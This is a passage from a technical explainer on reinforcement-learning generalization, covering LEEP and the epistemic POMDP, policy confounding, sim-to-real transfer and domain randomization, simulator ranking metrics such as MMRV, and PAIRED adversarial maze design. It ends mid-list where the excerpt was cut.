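Ghosh and colleagues generalize this. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience. Many environments are consistent with $\mathcal{D}$ but differ in how unseen levels behave. In the clothing game, each of these environments is a different rule for labelling pictures. Given a prior over environments, Bayes' rule gives a posterior $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$, the probability of each environment $\mathcal{M}$ given $\mathcal{D}$.

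Now imagine a game in which every episode begins with a secret draw of one $\mathcal{M}$ from this posterior. The agent sees the ordinary state, as before, but not which environment it is in. This is a partially observed problem even if each separate environment is fully observed. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" meaning that the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know rather than something its sensors can't detect. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this imagined game:

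$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

The best policies for partially observed problems generally use memory, because earlier events in an episode give information about what the agent can't observe. Standard training instead treats the training levels as an ordinary MDP, where an agent can always act optimally with a fixed response to each state.

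A policy that is optimal in nearly every possible environment can still have a poor average reward. In one of the paper's constructions, an action earns 1 per step in environment A and loses $c$ per step in environment B. If B has a probability of 1% and $c$ is 150, always taking the action is optimal with 99% probability but loses 0.51 per step on average. Choosing at random between this action and one worth 0 loses half as much.

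The best hedge may even be an action that is wrong in every possible environment. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. One switch earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, a second switch does the reverse, and staying put always earns 0. An agent that knew the environment would never stay put, but one that doesn't know and has no memory always should, because either switch loses 0.5 on average. Staying put also minimizes the maximum regret, since its regret is 1 per step in both environments, whereas either switch has a regret of 3 in one of them. An agent that remembered its rewards could do better by trying a switch once and seeing what it earned.

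Randomness helped in CoinRun, but it is useful only where the agent is uncertain, so adding the same amount everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left-right forks whose exit is either at the far left or at the far right. The best policy without memory chooses at random at the first fork, then keeps going the same way, and finds the exit on half of its attempts. With ten forks, a policy that chooses at random at every fork succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

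### How LEEP hedges between policies

Computing the posterior over whole games is impractical. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains several policies and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. (Researchers use ensembles of reward models for a similar purpose.) It works as follows:

1. Draw levels from the training set at random, with replacement, to make $n$ overlapping sets. The experiments use $n=4$.
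2. Start one policy for each set, and let each policy play only the levels in its own set.
3. Combine the policies. For every action, take the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Update each policy with PPO, adding a penalty for differing from the combination.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and use the combined policy at test time.

The loss for policy $\pi_i$ is

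$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i)=\mathcal{L}^{RL}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\max}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{RL}$ is the usual PPO loss, $\pi_{\max}$ is the combined policy, $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and a fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging them would give left a probability of 0.7. LEEP instead takes the highest probability any policy gives each direction, which is 0.9 for both, and rescales these to 0.5 each. A single policy can therefore keep a direction likely even when the other three favor the other one. When all four favor the same direction, the combined policy favors it too.

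The experiments with LEEP used four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores. Agents trained on 200 levels at the easy setting. LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish, where its results varied less between seeds than PPO's. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP's test return did not decline in this way.

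The team also tested which parts of the algorithm matter in Maze and Heist. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the policies worked worse than taking the maximum. A similarly structured method, designed for learning several tasks at once, sped up training but didn't produce LEEP's improvement on new levels.

The evidence is promising but narrow. Ghosh and colleagues chose games with large gaps and tuned $\alpha$ on Maze, one of the games where they report success. They also acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation of a posterior. A more fundamental limitation is that LEEP's derivation covers only policies without memory. The best strategy in the clothing game was to eliminate wrong answers, which such a policy can't do, although it can guess at random with well-chosen probabilities.

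### Habits that hold only on the usual path

Testing on new levels exposed all of these failures. Another kind of failure can go undetected even when the agent is tested on the whole range of levels, as long as it always takes its usual route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe this failure in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles on a policy, it keeps visiting the same places in the same order. Facts that are independent in the environment then always occur together in its experience, and it may learn to rely on the coincidence. They call this policy confounding because the policy is the common cause that makes the facts coincide.

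Key2Door is a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version with positions 0 to 6, in which the agent sees its position and whether it has the key. Opening the door with the key gives a reward of 1, reaching it without the key gives 0, and each step subtracts 0.01. Training episodes always start at position 2, so a competent agent goes left for the key and then right to the door. It always has the key from position 3 onwards, so it no longer needs to check.

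Suau calculated how strong this coincidence is for policies that differ in how often they choose the best action. The last two columns give the advantage of moving right at position 6, which is the value of that move minus the average value of being at that position.

| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key at position 6 | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
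| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key at position 6 in 83% of cases. Once it makes the right move 90% of the time, it lacks the key there in fewer than one in a thousand cases. A policy that checks for the key and one that looks only at its position therefore behave almost identically, and running more episodes from position 2 barely helps to tell them apart. Starting both at position 6 without the key shows the difference immediately. The policy that looks only at its position walks to the door and earns 0, while going back for the key would still earn nearly 0.9.

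Suau and colleagues found this pattern in all three of their small environments. PPO's return in the altered test version first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one route. Deep Q-networks did well in both the training and altered versions. They learn from a buffer of past experience that includes episodes from earlier, less settled policies, while PPO learns only from experience collected by its current policy. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, the deep Q-networks also did worse in the altered versions.

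In another environment, the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to choose at the end. The agent learns to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, and soon relies on its position instead of the signal to choose the goal. If a patch of ice then pushes it onto the other path, it goes to the wrong goal. Suau and colleagues also tested for this reliance directly by swapping the colour in the agent's record of past observations and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap greatly changed the probabilities near the goals, but after 100,000 it affected them only at the start. This test doesn't require ice, but someone must first suspect that the signal is involved.

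Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the habit in the Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door. The table suggests it failed in Key2Door because, with two possible actions, the agent still makes the right move about 90% of the time, which leaves the coincidence almost perfect.

Suau proposes training on advantages instead of raw action values. A successful move at position 6 has a raw value of 1 no matter how common it is, so frequent successes dominate training. Its advantage shrinks to 0.006 as it becomes routine, while the rare arrival without the key gets a strong negative signal of −0.994. Agents trained this way did well in the altered versions of all three environments. PPO normally uses advantages, but most implementations rescale them within each batch. When Suau added that rescaling, the benefit disappeared, which may explain PPO's earlier failures. He draws no conclusion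 about more complex environments, since these three were built to produce the problem.

### Stating what changed between training and test

A fixed policy's score is easier to interpret if the evaluator says what was different in the test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* offers a format in which the evaluator names the component that changed and says whether it changed between training and evaluation or while the agent was acting. The component can be one of the four illustrated earlier with gridworld examples, or it can be the policy's implementation (for instance, new hardware may use lower numerical precision). A claim of robustness then covers only the changes tested.

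The taxonomy paper's reanalysis of a benchmark in which simulated robot hands work from camera images shows why the component matters. Under large changes of colour, a method called PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and another, SGQN, 32%. Under large changes of camera position, PIE-G fell to 16% and SGQN reached 51%. Someone who read only that PIE-G was "robust to visual changes" might choose the wrong method for a robot whose camera could move.

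The format would have prevented the misreading of Procgen's fixed-sequence scores, because an evaluator would have had to write that nothing changed between training and test, so the scores couldn't support a claim about other levels. The format is less helpful with the clothing game. New pictures count as a change of initial state if "training" means the 10,000 pictures the agent saw, but as no change if it means the source they came from. Either way, the entry doesn't show that the agent will repeat its mistakes.

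For policy confounding, the format identifies the missing test but not the cause of the failure. Starting at position 6 changes the initial state, and adding ice changes the dynamics. But the share of visits to position 6 without the key falls from 17% to almost nothing during training only because the policy improves, and the taxonomy explicitly excludes differences produced by learning from what counts as a shift.

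Naming the component is also not specific enough. In Key2Door, an evaluator could move the start from position 2 to position 1 and truthfully report success under a changed initial state, because an agent with the bad habit still goes left for the key from there. In the taxonomy's own data, a driving agent trained with a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 in mildly different weather, but 3.3 on new road layouts, yet the taxonomy classes both changes as initial-state shifts.

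A useful report has to give the exact settings used in training and testing. For Key2Door, it might state that the agent started only at position 2 in training, that it started at every position from 0 to 6 in testing, both with and without the key, and that everything else stayed the same. For a Procgen game, it should also give the number of training levels, since training on 500 levels and training on 10,000 can lead to very different test scores.

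## Robot policies that score alike in simulation

A game developer can test an agent on new levels from the generator that produced its training levels, but a robot has to work in the physical world. Developers still train many robot policies in simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once without breaking anything. However, a simulator needs a value for every physical quantity that affects the task, and developers rarely know the true values.

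### What a robot simulator leaves open

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a robot arm to insert a peg, screw a leg into a table and slide a drawer into its box. They varied more than 30 quantities during training, including these:

| Free parameter | Values in training |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the robot's surfaces (static) | 0.3 to 1.2 |
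| Mass of the object to insert | 0.02 to 0.2 kg |
| Delay before the motors respond | 0, 1 or 2 time steps |
| Position of the outside cameras | up to 5 cm off along each axis |
| Lighting | 920 different lighting conditions |

Contact between surfaces is harder to capture in a few numbers, and policies can rely on how a simulator models it. Some of Yin's policies learned to turn the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, which often failed on the real arm. Others dropped the peg above the hole and caught it again at a better angle, which takes precise timing. The team also found that if the simulated gripper's joints were too loosely coupled, the gripper flexed like a spring, and a policy could exploit bending that the real gripper doesn't allow.

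A policy can depend on the simulator's friction coefficient without this showing in its score. Suppose two fingers hold a part that weighs 2 newtons. If each finger presses with a force of $F$ newtons and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, friction can support a weight of $2\mu F$, so the grip holds when $F\ge 1/\mu$. The simulator sets $\mu=0.5$, so each finger must press with at least 2 newtons. One policy presses with 2.1 newtons and another with 3, and neither ever drops the part in simulation. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger must press with at least 2.5 newtons, so the gentler policy drops the part every time. A reward with a small penalty for effort would have favoured the gentler policy in training.

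### Ties in simulation that broke on hardware

Wang, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2022) report a near tie in simulation in *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer*. Their three-fingered robot must carry a cube through a series of target positions. The score is the negative of the accumulated position error, so scores closer to zero are better. Different training runs produced different techniques. The best "cradling" policy, which held the cube between the robot's forearms, scored −6,349 in simulation, and the best "pinching" policy, which used the fingertips, scored −6,198. On the real robot, where the cube slipped more easily, cradling scored −14,207 and pinching −11,489. Each figure averages ten episodes, and the difference on the real robot is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

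The team also trained the same algorithm from three random seeds. After a final stage of training with varied physics, the three policies were close in simulation, but their order on real robots was exactly the reverse:

| Seed | Score in simulation | Score on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5,825 | −8,922 |
| 200 | −6,147 | −8,535 |
| 123 | −6,253 | −7,030 |

The gap between the best and worst policies grew from 428 points to 1,892. The ranking of three policies would exactly reverse by chance one time in six, so the larger gap is better evidence than the reversal.

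*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) reports a much bigger difference between policies for robots that search a home for an object such as a couch. The researchers scanned a real home to build a simulated replica, then ran three policies on the same ten episodes in both. The classical policy builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area. The modular policy builds the same map but uses reinforcement learning to decide where to look. The end-to-end policy is one neural network that turns camera images into movements, trained first by imitation (copying recorded demonstrations) and then by reinforcement learning. Each policy found the object in eight of the ten simulated episodes. In the real home, the classical and modular policies each succeeded in nine episodes, while the end-to-end policy failed in all ten.

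Gervet and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between simulated and real images. The map contains labelled objects and obstacles and looks much the same in a real or simulated home, but the end-to-end network takes the images themselves as input. To measure how much the images differ, the team tested a separate object-labelling model trained on simulated images. Its average precision fell from 0.45 on simulated images to 0.10 on real ones.

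The study's best-known result, a drop in end-to-end success from 77% in simulation to 23% in reality, compares two different versions of the policy. The version that scored 77% on the simulated benchmark never succeeded in the real home. The version that reached 23% across six real homes had scored 48% in simulation.

Neither study isolates the effect of a tie in simulator scores. Gervet and colleagues compared three policies with different designs, so their result doesn't show how much policies from one training procedure can differ. Wang and colleagues kept the procedure fixed but used only three seeds. A better-controlled experiment would train dozens of policies the same way, keep those whose simulator scores agree within measurement error, and run each of them many times on hardware.

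### Domain randomization

If nobody knows the true friction, a developer can train on many values. Domain randomization means training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution $p$, so that the policy maximizes its average return over them:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right].$$

The usual procedure, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes it, begins with an ordinary simulator:

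1. Build the simulator and calibrate it roughly against the real robot.
2. Choose a range for each uncertain parameter, wide enough to include the real value.
3. Draw a new value of every parameter at the start of each episode.
4. Update the policy to raise its average return over these episodes. Many developers give it a memory, so that it can adapt during an episode.
5. Put the policy on the real robot without further training.

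In an early demonstration involving vision rather than control, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a humanoid hand to solve the cube, also only in simulation. Their automatic version of domain randomization generates increasingly difficult environments, so nobody has to set the final ranges of variation in advance. Policies with memory showed signs of adapting to the environment they were in.

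In the gripper example, training on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7 would teach a policy to press with at least 3.3 newtons. That would hold the part at the real value of 0.4, though with more force than necessary. If the part breaks above 4 newtons and the training range extends down to 0.2, no single force works for the whole range, because the slipperiest parts need 5 newtons. A policy without memory must then fail at some friction levels, but one with memory could start gently and tighten its grip when the part slips.

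Wang and colleagues measured both the benefit and the cost, averaging over their three seeds:

| Training | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −6,367 | −11,864 |
| No randomization, then fine-tuning with it | −6,075 | −8,162 |
| Randomization from the start | −9,913 | −15,936 |

Fine-tuning with randomization reduced the error by 5% in simulation and 31% on hardware, so the improvement would have been hard to see from simulator scores alone. The fine-tuned policies also trained for longer, which may account for part of the improvement. When randomization was used from the start, the agent struggled to learn the task and did worse both in simulation and on hardware.

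Ranges also protect only against changes that the developer thought to include. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tested policies on a humanoid robot with modified feet and extra batteries, walking on a soft gym mat. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization collapsed for all three seeds, while those trained with the paper's method, which disturbs the joint torques, kept walking steadily. Even within the ranges, uniform sampling can give inconsistent policies. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) tested five policies per method on real robots and found that results varied less when the training method chose the settings than when it sampled them uniformly. A related approach, in which an adversary picks the levels, is covered in the discussion of mazes below.

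### Measuring the real parameters

Engineers can measure the real value instead of covering every plausible one, which they call system identification. Yin and colleagues moved their real arm through motions that covered a wide range of speeds and recorded its joint angles. A search algorithm then adjusted the simulated joints' friction, inertia and motor delay until the simulated arm followed the recording. The typical error was about 7 degrees with those three parameters at zero and under 2 degrees after fitting.

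Measuring a parameter narrows the range of values that a policy must handle. If an engineer finds that the gripper's friction coefficient is between 0.37 and 0.43, a policy needs to press with 2.7 newtons instead of 3.3. But the measurement requires the real robot and may not hold for another robot. Wang and colleagues ran one policy trained without randomization on three robots of the same design, and its score ranged from −9,913 to −12,175. Also, fitting a simulator to measurements can adjust only the parameters it contains.

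Many teams therefore combine the two methods. Yin and colleagues randomized joint friction and inertia within 20% of the fitted values. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) alternated between training in simulation and running the policy a few times on the real robot. They used each set of real runs to correct the distribution of simulated parameters.

Even with both methods, Yin's simulator predicted real success rates poorly. The final policies, which worked from camera images, succeeded with the peg 55% of the time in simulation and 85% on the real arm (41 trials), with the table leg 44% in simulation and 56% on the real arm (55 trials), and with the drawer 84% in simulation and 15% on the real arm (52 trials). The team attributes the failures with the drawer to small remaining control errors. A real trial counted as a failure only if a person had to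 intervene, which may partly explain why the success rate with the peg was higher on the real arm.

### How well simulator scores rank policies

A developer choosing between policies doesn't need accurate success rates, as long as the simulator puts the policies in the right order. Researchers use three measures to check this against real trials. Pearson's correlation $r$ is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation $\rho$ uses only the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks and there are $N$ policies without exact ties,

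$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

The third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. For each policy, it finds all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success rate among them, and averages these over the policies:

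$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_i\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ are in the wrong order}],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Lower values are better. Here are four invented policies in two invented simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
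| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pearson's $r$ | | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.150 |

Each simulator swaps one neighbouring pair in the ranking, so both have the same Spearman correlation. Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which differ by 0.05 in reality, so its MMRV is $(0.05+0.05+0+0)/4=0.025$. Simulator 2 swaps C and D, which differ by 0.30, so its MMRV is six times as large.

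Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common robots. They fitted the simulated controllers to recorded motions and pasted real photographs behind the simulated objects. Over about 1,500 evaluation episodes, simulated and real performance were strongly correlated. The policies had learned by imitation from real data. The correlation may not hold for policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, because they can learn to exploit the simulator.

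Most later studies also use imitation. The most informative comparison is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The study tested five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones. It changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle, and ranked the policies separately for each kind of change.

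| Simulator | Average Spearman's $\rho$ | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no changes of object) | 0.40 | 0.128 |

REALM, the best of the three, ranked the same policy first under all four kinds of change, which was correct for three of them. It ranked another policy second every time, which was correct for only one. With only five policies, a random order reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so one such result is weak evidence. Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations in REALM raised REALM's average correlation to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best, while 20 made the simulator worse at predicting which changes would hurt most. The experimenters identified the best number of demonstrations using the same real trials they used to measure the correlation, so the gain may be smaller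 for new policies.

Other recent studies report good agreement between simulation and reality from fewer policies or tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) found a strong correlation across six pairs of real and simulated environments, with 20 real trials per policy in each. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality with three policies on one task. Two succeeded both in simulation and in reality and one failed in both, which is an easy distinction to reproduce. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), three policies ranked in the same order in simulation and reality in all four settings tested. The correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. One policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot, but the simulation did not predict how often such accidents happened in reality.

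### When the policies are nearly equal

These correlations come from policies that often differ greatly in quality, so they are weak evidence of how well a simulator ranks policies that nearly tie. In the invented example, simulator 1 has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but still gives the wrong policy the highest score. Nearly all of that correlation comes from C and D being much worse than A and B.

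Pooling tasks can hide the problem further. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates one correlation over 16 combinations of method and task, because four methods per task are too few for a stable ranking. This is a reasonable response to small samples, but the correlation then partly reflects differences between tasks. Suppose that in reality policies A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 30% and 20% on a hard one. If a simulator swaps A's and B's scores within each task, it ranks the worse policy higher both times, but the pooled Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is still 0.95.

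Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on four tasks, but concludes only that a policy that does substantially better in its simulator is likely to do better in reality. Developers often need to detect smaller differences, because they improve a policy in small steps. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn gains in a simulator into real ones.

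Khor and Weng (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*. They trained a humanoid robot to walk by reinforcement learning and saved policies from stretches of two runs where the training reward had roughly levelled off. They then ranked 13 of these policies by their average reward while stepping in place on the real robot. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of less than 0.25 with the simulator's ranking and a negative correlation with the training reward.

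A second group of five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. When Khor and Weng scored them with a reward that combined posture, joint movement and stability, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality. When they scored only torso stability, the correlation fell to −0.3. The policies and the simulator were the same in both cases, so how far a simulator can be trusted also depends on what the evaluator measures.

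To separate such policies without more hardware trials, Khor and Weng rank them by a pessimistic version of the simulator score. If $q$ is the distribution of states that a policy visits in simulation and $\psi(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, they calculate

$$\min_{\rho}\sum_s\psi(s)\,\rho(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,q)\le k,$$

where $\rho$ is now a distribution over the same states and $k$ limits how far it may depart from $q$. (In practice, they replace the limit with a stricter one that is easier to compute.) Suppose one policy earns 0.9 in every state, while another earns 1 in nine-tenths of its states and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.9. If the reweighting doubles the share of bad states, the uneven policy drops to 0.8 and the steady one stays at 0.9.

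This raised the Spearman correlation to as much as 0.55 for the 13 policies, and from −0.3 to as much as 0.9 for the five. The best results depend on $k$, and Khor and Weng give no way to choose it before seeing the hardware results. They also offer a proof that the pessimistic score ranks policies at least as well as the ordinary one. The proof assumes that reweighting reduces the variance of the reward, but for the uneven policy above, reweighting raises it from 0.09 to 0.16.

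Yin and colleagues use a simpler test. They train policies from several random seeds, add random noise to each policy's actions in simulation, and keep the policy that succeeds most often. A policy that relies on catching a falling peg should do badly under noise, even if it scores as well as the others without noise. They report that this score correlates well with real-world performance but don't give the correlation.

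Policies with similar success rates are also hard to rank in real trials. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 75%, a team would need about 560 real trials of each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. With the 120 trials per policy in *PolaRiS*, the expected difference would be only about one standard error. The comparison of REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER used about 45 real trials per policy for each kind of change, so some of the simulators' apparent ranking mistakes may be errors in the real ranking.

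## Maze agents trained against an adversary that places the walls

Domain randomization works less well for walls than for quantities like friction, where a developer can name a plausible range. A program that scatters blocks at random over a grid usually produces a cluttered room and almost never a maze with long corridors and dead ends, so the agent gets little practice at turning back from a dead end. A developer could design a better distribution by hand, but that takes time and requires knowing which layouts will matter.

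Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses training levels in response to the agent's progress. The developer names only the free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. Formally, the algorithm maps the agent's current policy to a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomization is the special case in which the distribution is the same for every policy.

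### Three rules for choosing a policy

Imagine four mazes. In the first three, the agent can reach the goal and the best possible return is 1. In the fourth, walls surround the goal and the best possible return is 0. Three policies earn the following returns:

| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 | Maze 4 | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.8 |
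| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Policy C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Domain randomization weights every maze equally and favours A, which has the highest average return. A worst-case rule ranks policies by their minimum return, but all three tie at 0 because of maze 4. In training, an adversary that follows this rule can keep building mazes with unreachable goals, from which the agent learns nothing. Minimax regret picks B. An adversary that maximizes regret would give maze 3 to A and maze 1 or 2 to C, and it would gain nothing from building maze 4, where every policy has zero regret.

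These rules come from decision theory, and Dennis and colleagues trace them to Laplace (equal weights), Wald (worst case) and Savage (minimax regret). They are meant for decisions with unknown probabilities. If a developer knows the four mazes are equally common in deployment, A is the better choice.

The worst-case rule would also select B if maze 4 were removed, but unsolvable levels are only one of its problems. In one of Dennis's examples, one policy earns 0 in each of two levels, while another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule selects the first policy, which avoids losing 1 point in the second level but gives up 100 in the first.

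Changing the weights in the average doesn't always help either. In another example, a steady policy earns 75 in each of five levels. Five other policies each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Whatever weights the developer chooses, the weighted averages of these five policies have a mean of 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy. The steady policy's largest regret is 25, while each of the others has a largest regret of 100, so the steady policy is the minimax regret choice.

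### How PAIRED estimates regret

Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly built maze. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates it with a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, the antagonist is its rival, and the adversary builds the mazes. All three learn with PPO. Each round of training works as follows:

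1. The adversary starts with an empty grid of 13 by 13 tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in this maze. They see only a 5-by-5 patch of tiles at a time, so they need memory.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update their policies to increase this difference, and the protagonist updates its policy to reduce it.

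If $\tau^P$ and $\tau^A$ are episodes played by the protagonist and the antagonist in level $\theta$, the estimate is

$$\text{Regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U_\theta(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U_\theta(\tau^P)\right].$$

Using the antagonist's best episode instead of its average can bring PAIRED's regret estimate closer to the true value. If both agents solve a maze half the time and success earns 1, the protagonist's true regret is 0.5, but the difference between their average returns is 0. With four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once in 15 cases out of 16, so PAIRED's estimate averages about 0.44.

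The estimate also makes the adversary start with easy mazes. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$, with a limit of $T$ steps, earns $1-0.9M/T$. If the limit is 250 steps, an antagonist earns 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 in one it solves in 200. If the protagonist fails in both, the adversary gets over three times as much reward for the easier maze. Once the protagonist can solve easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones to earn anything.

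This process can't start if the antagonist never succeeds. Dennis and colleagues tried another adversary that moved across the grid tile by tile, choosing what to put on each. The agents solved mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version described above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary mostly built impossible mazes. Neither agent could learn from these, so the estimated regret gave the adversary no signal to improve.

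### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem says when minimax regret leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. It has three conditions:

- Every return counts clearly as either a success or a failure.
- The returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- At least one policy succeeds in every solvable level.

In the proof, a policy that succeeds in every solvable level has regret smaller than the gap in every level. Any policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there, so it can't be the minimax regret choice.

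The maze reward doesn't meet the second condition. The reward is between 0.1 and nearly 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so two successes can differ by nearly 0.9, while the worst success is only 0.1 better than a failure. A careful policy that solves every maze but scores 0.28 in a short one where 0.95 was possible has a regret of 0.67 in that maze. A hasty policy that fails only in long mazes, where the best possible return is 0.3, has a maximum regret of about 0.3 if it is fast everywhere else. The hasty policy would therefore rank higher under minimax regret. A reward between 0.6 and 1 for success would meet the condition, because successes would differ by at most 0.4 and the worst would be 0.6 better than a failure.

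Under the second theorem, the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy if the training game meets two conditions. The players must be at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the antagonist and adversary must jointly play a best response to the protagonist. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single opponent in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, then applies the standard minimax theorem.

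An equilibrium can still leave the protagonist useless. If neither agent can solve any maze and the adversary builds an impossible one, no player gains by changing strategy alone. The agents can't solve this maze whatever they do, and a different maze would earn the adversary nothing while the antagonist remains incompetent. The assumption about joint play rules out this equilibrium, because a solvable maze combined with an antagonist that can solve it would produce positive regret. Dennis and colleagues also tested versions that replaced the fixed antagonist with the best of several agents, which breaks this assumption, and those versions did worse. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium.

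### Results on hand-designed mazes

Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists, without further training, on levels that people had designed. On two simple levels that only changed the number of blocks, agents trained on random levels did about as well as PAIRED's. The two hardest levels separated them:

| Test level | PAIRED | Worst-case adversary | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
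| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage covers 50 trials, ten for each of five training seeds. PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth 20 times and Maze 9 times. Trials with the same seed use the same trained agent, so one very good agent could account for 20 percentage points alone. Each row also covers only one level, which is weak evidence about mazes in general. The team chose the training settings with the help of another labyrinth and another maze, so the settings may have suited this kind of test. Still, agents trained on random levels failed all 100 trials on these two levels, so agents probably learn something from PAIRED that they don't learn from random levels.

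### Keeping and editing difficult levels

PAIRED's adversary learns slowly, and later methods dropped it. Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels, keeps a buffer of those that look most useful for training, and returns to them often. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, connected PLR to minimax regret and found that it should train on less data. Their robust version repeats these steps:

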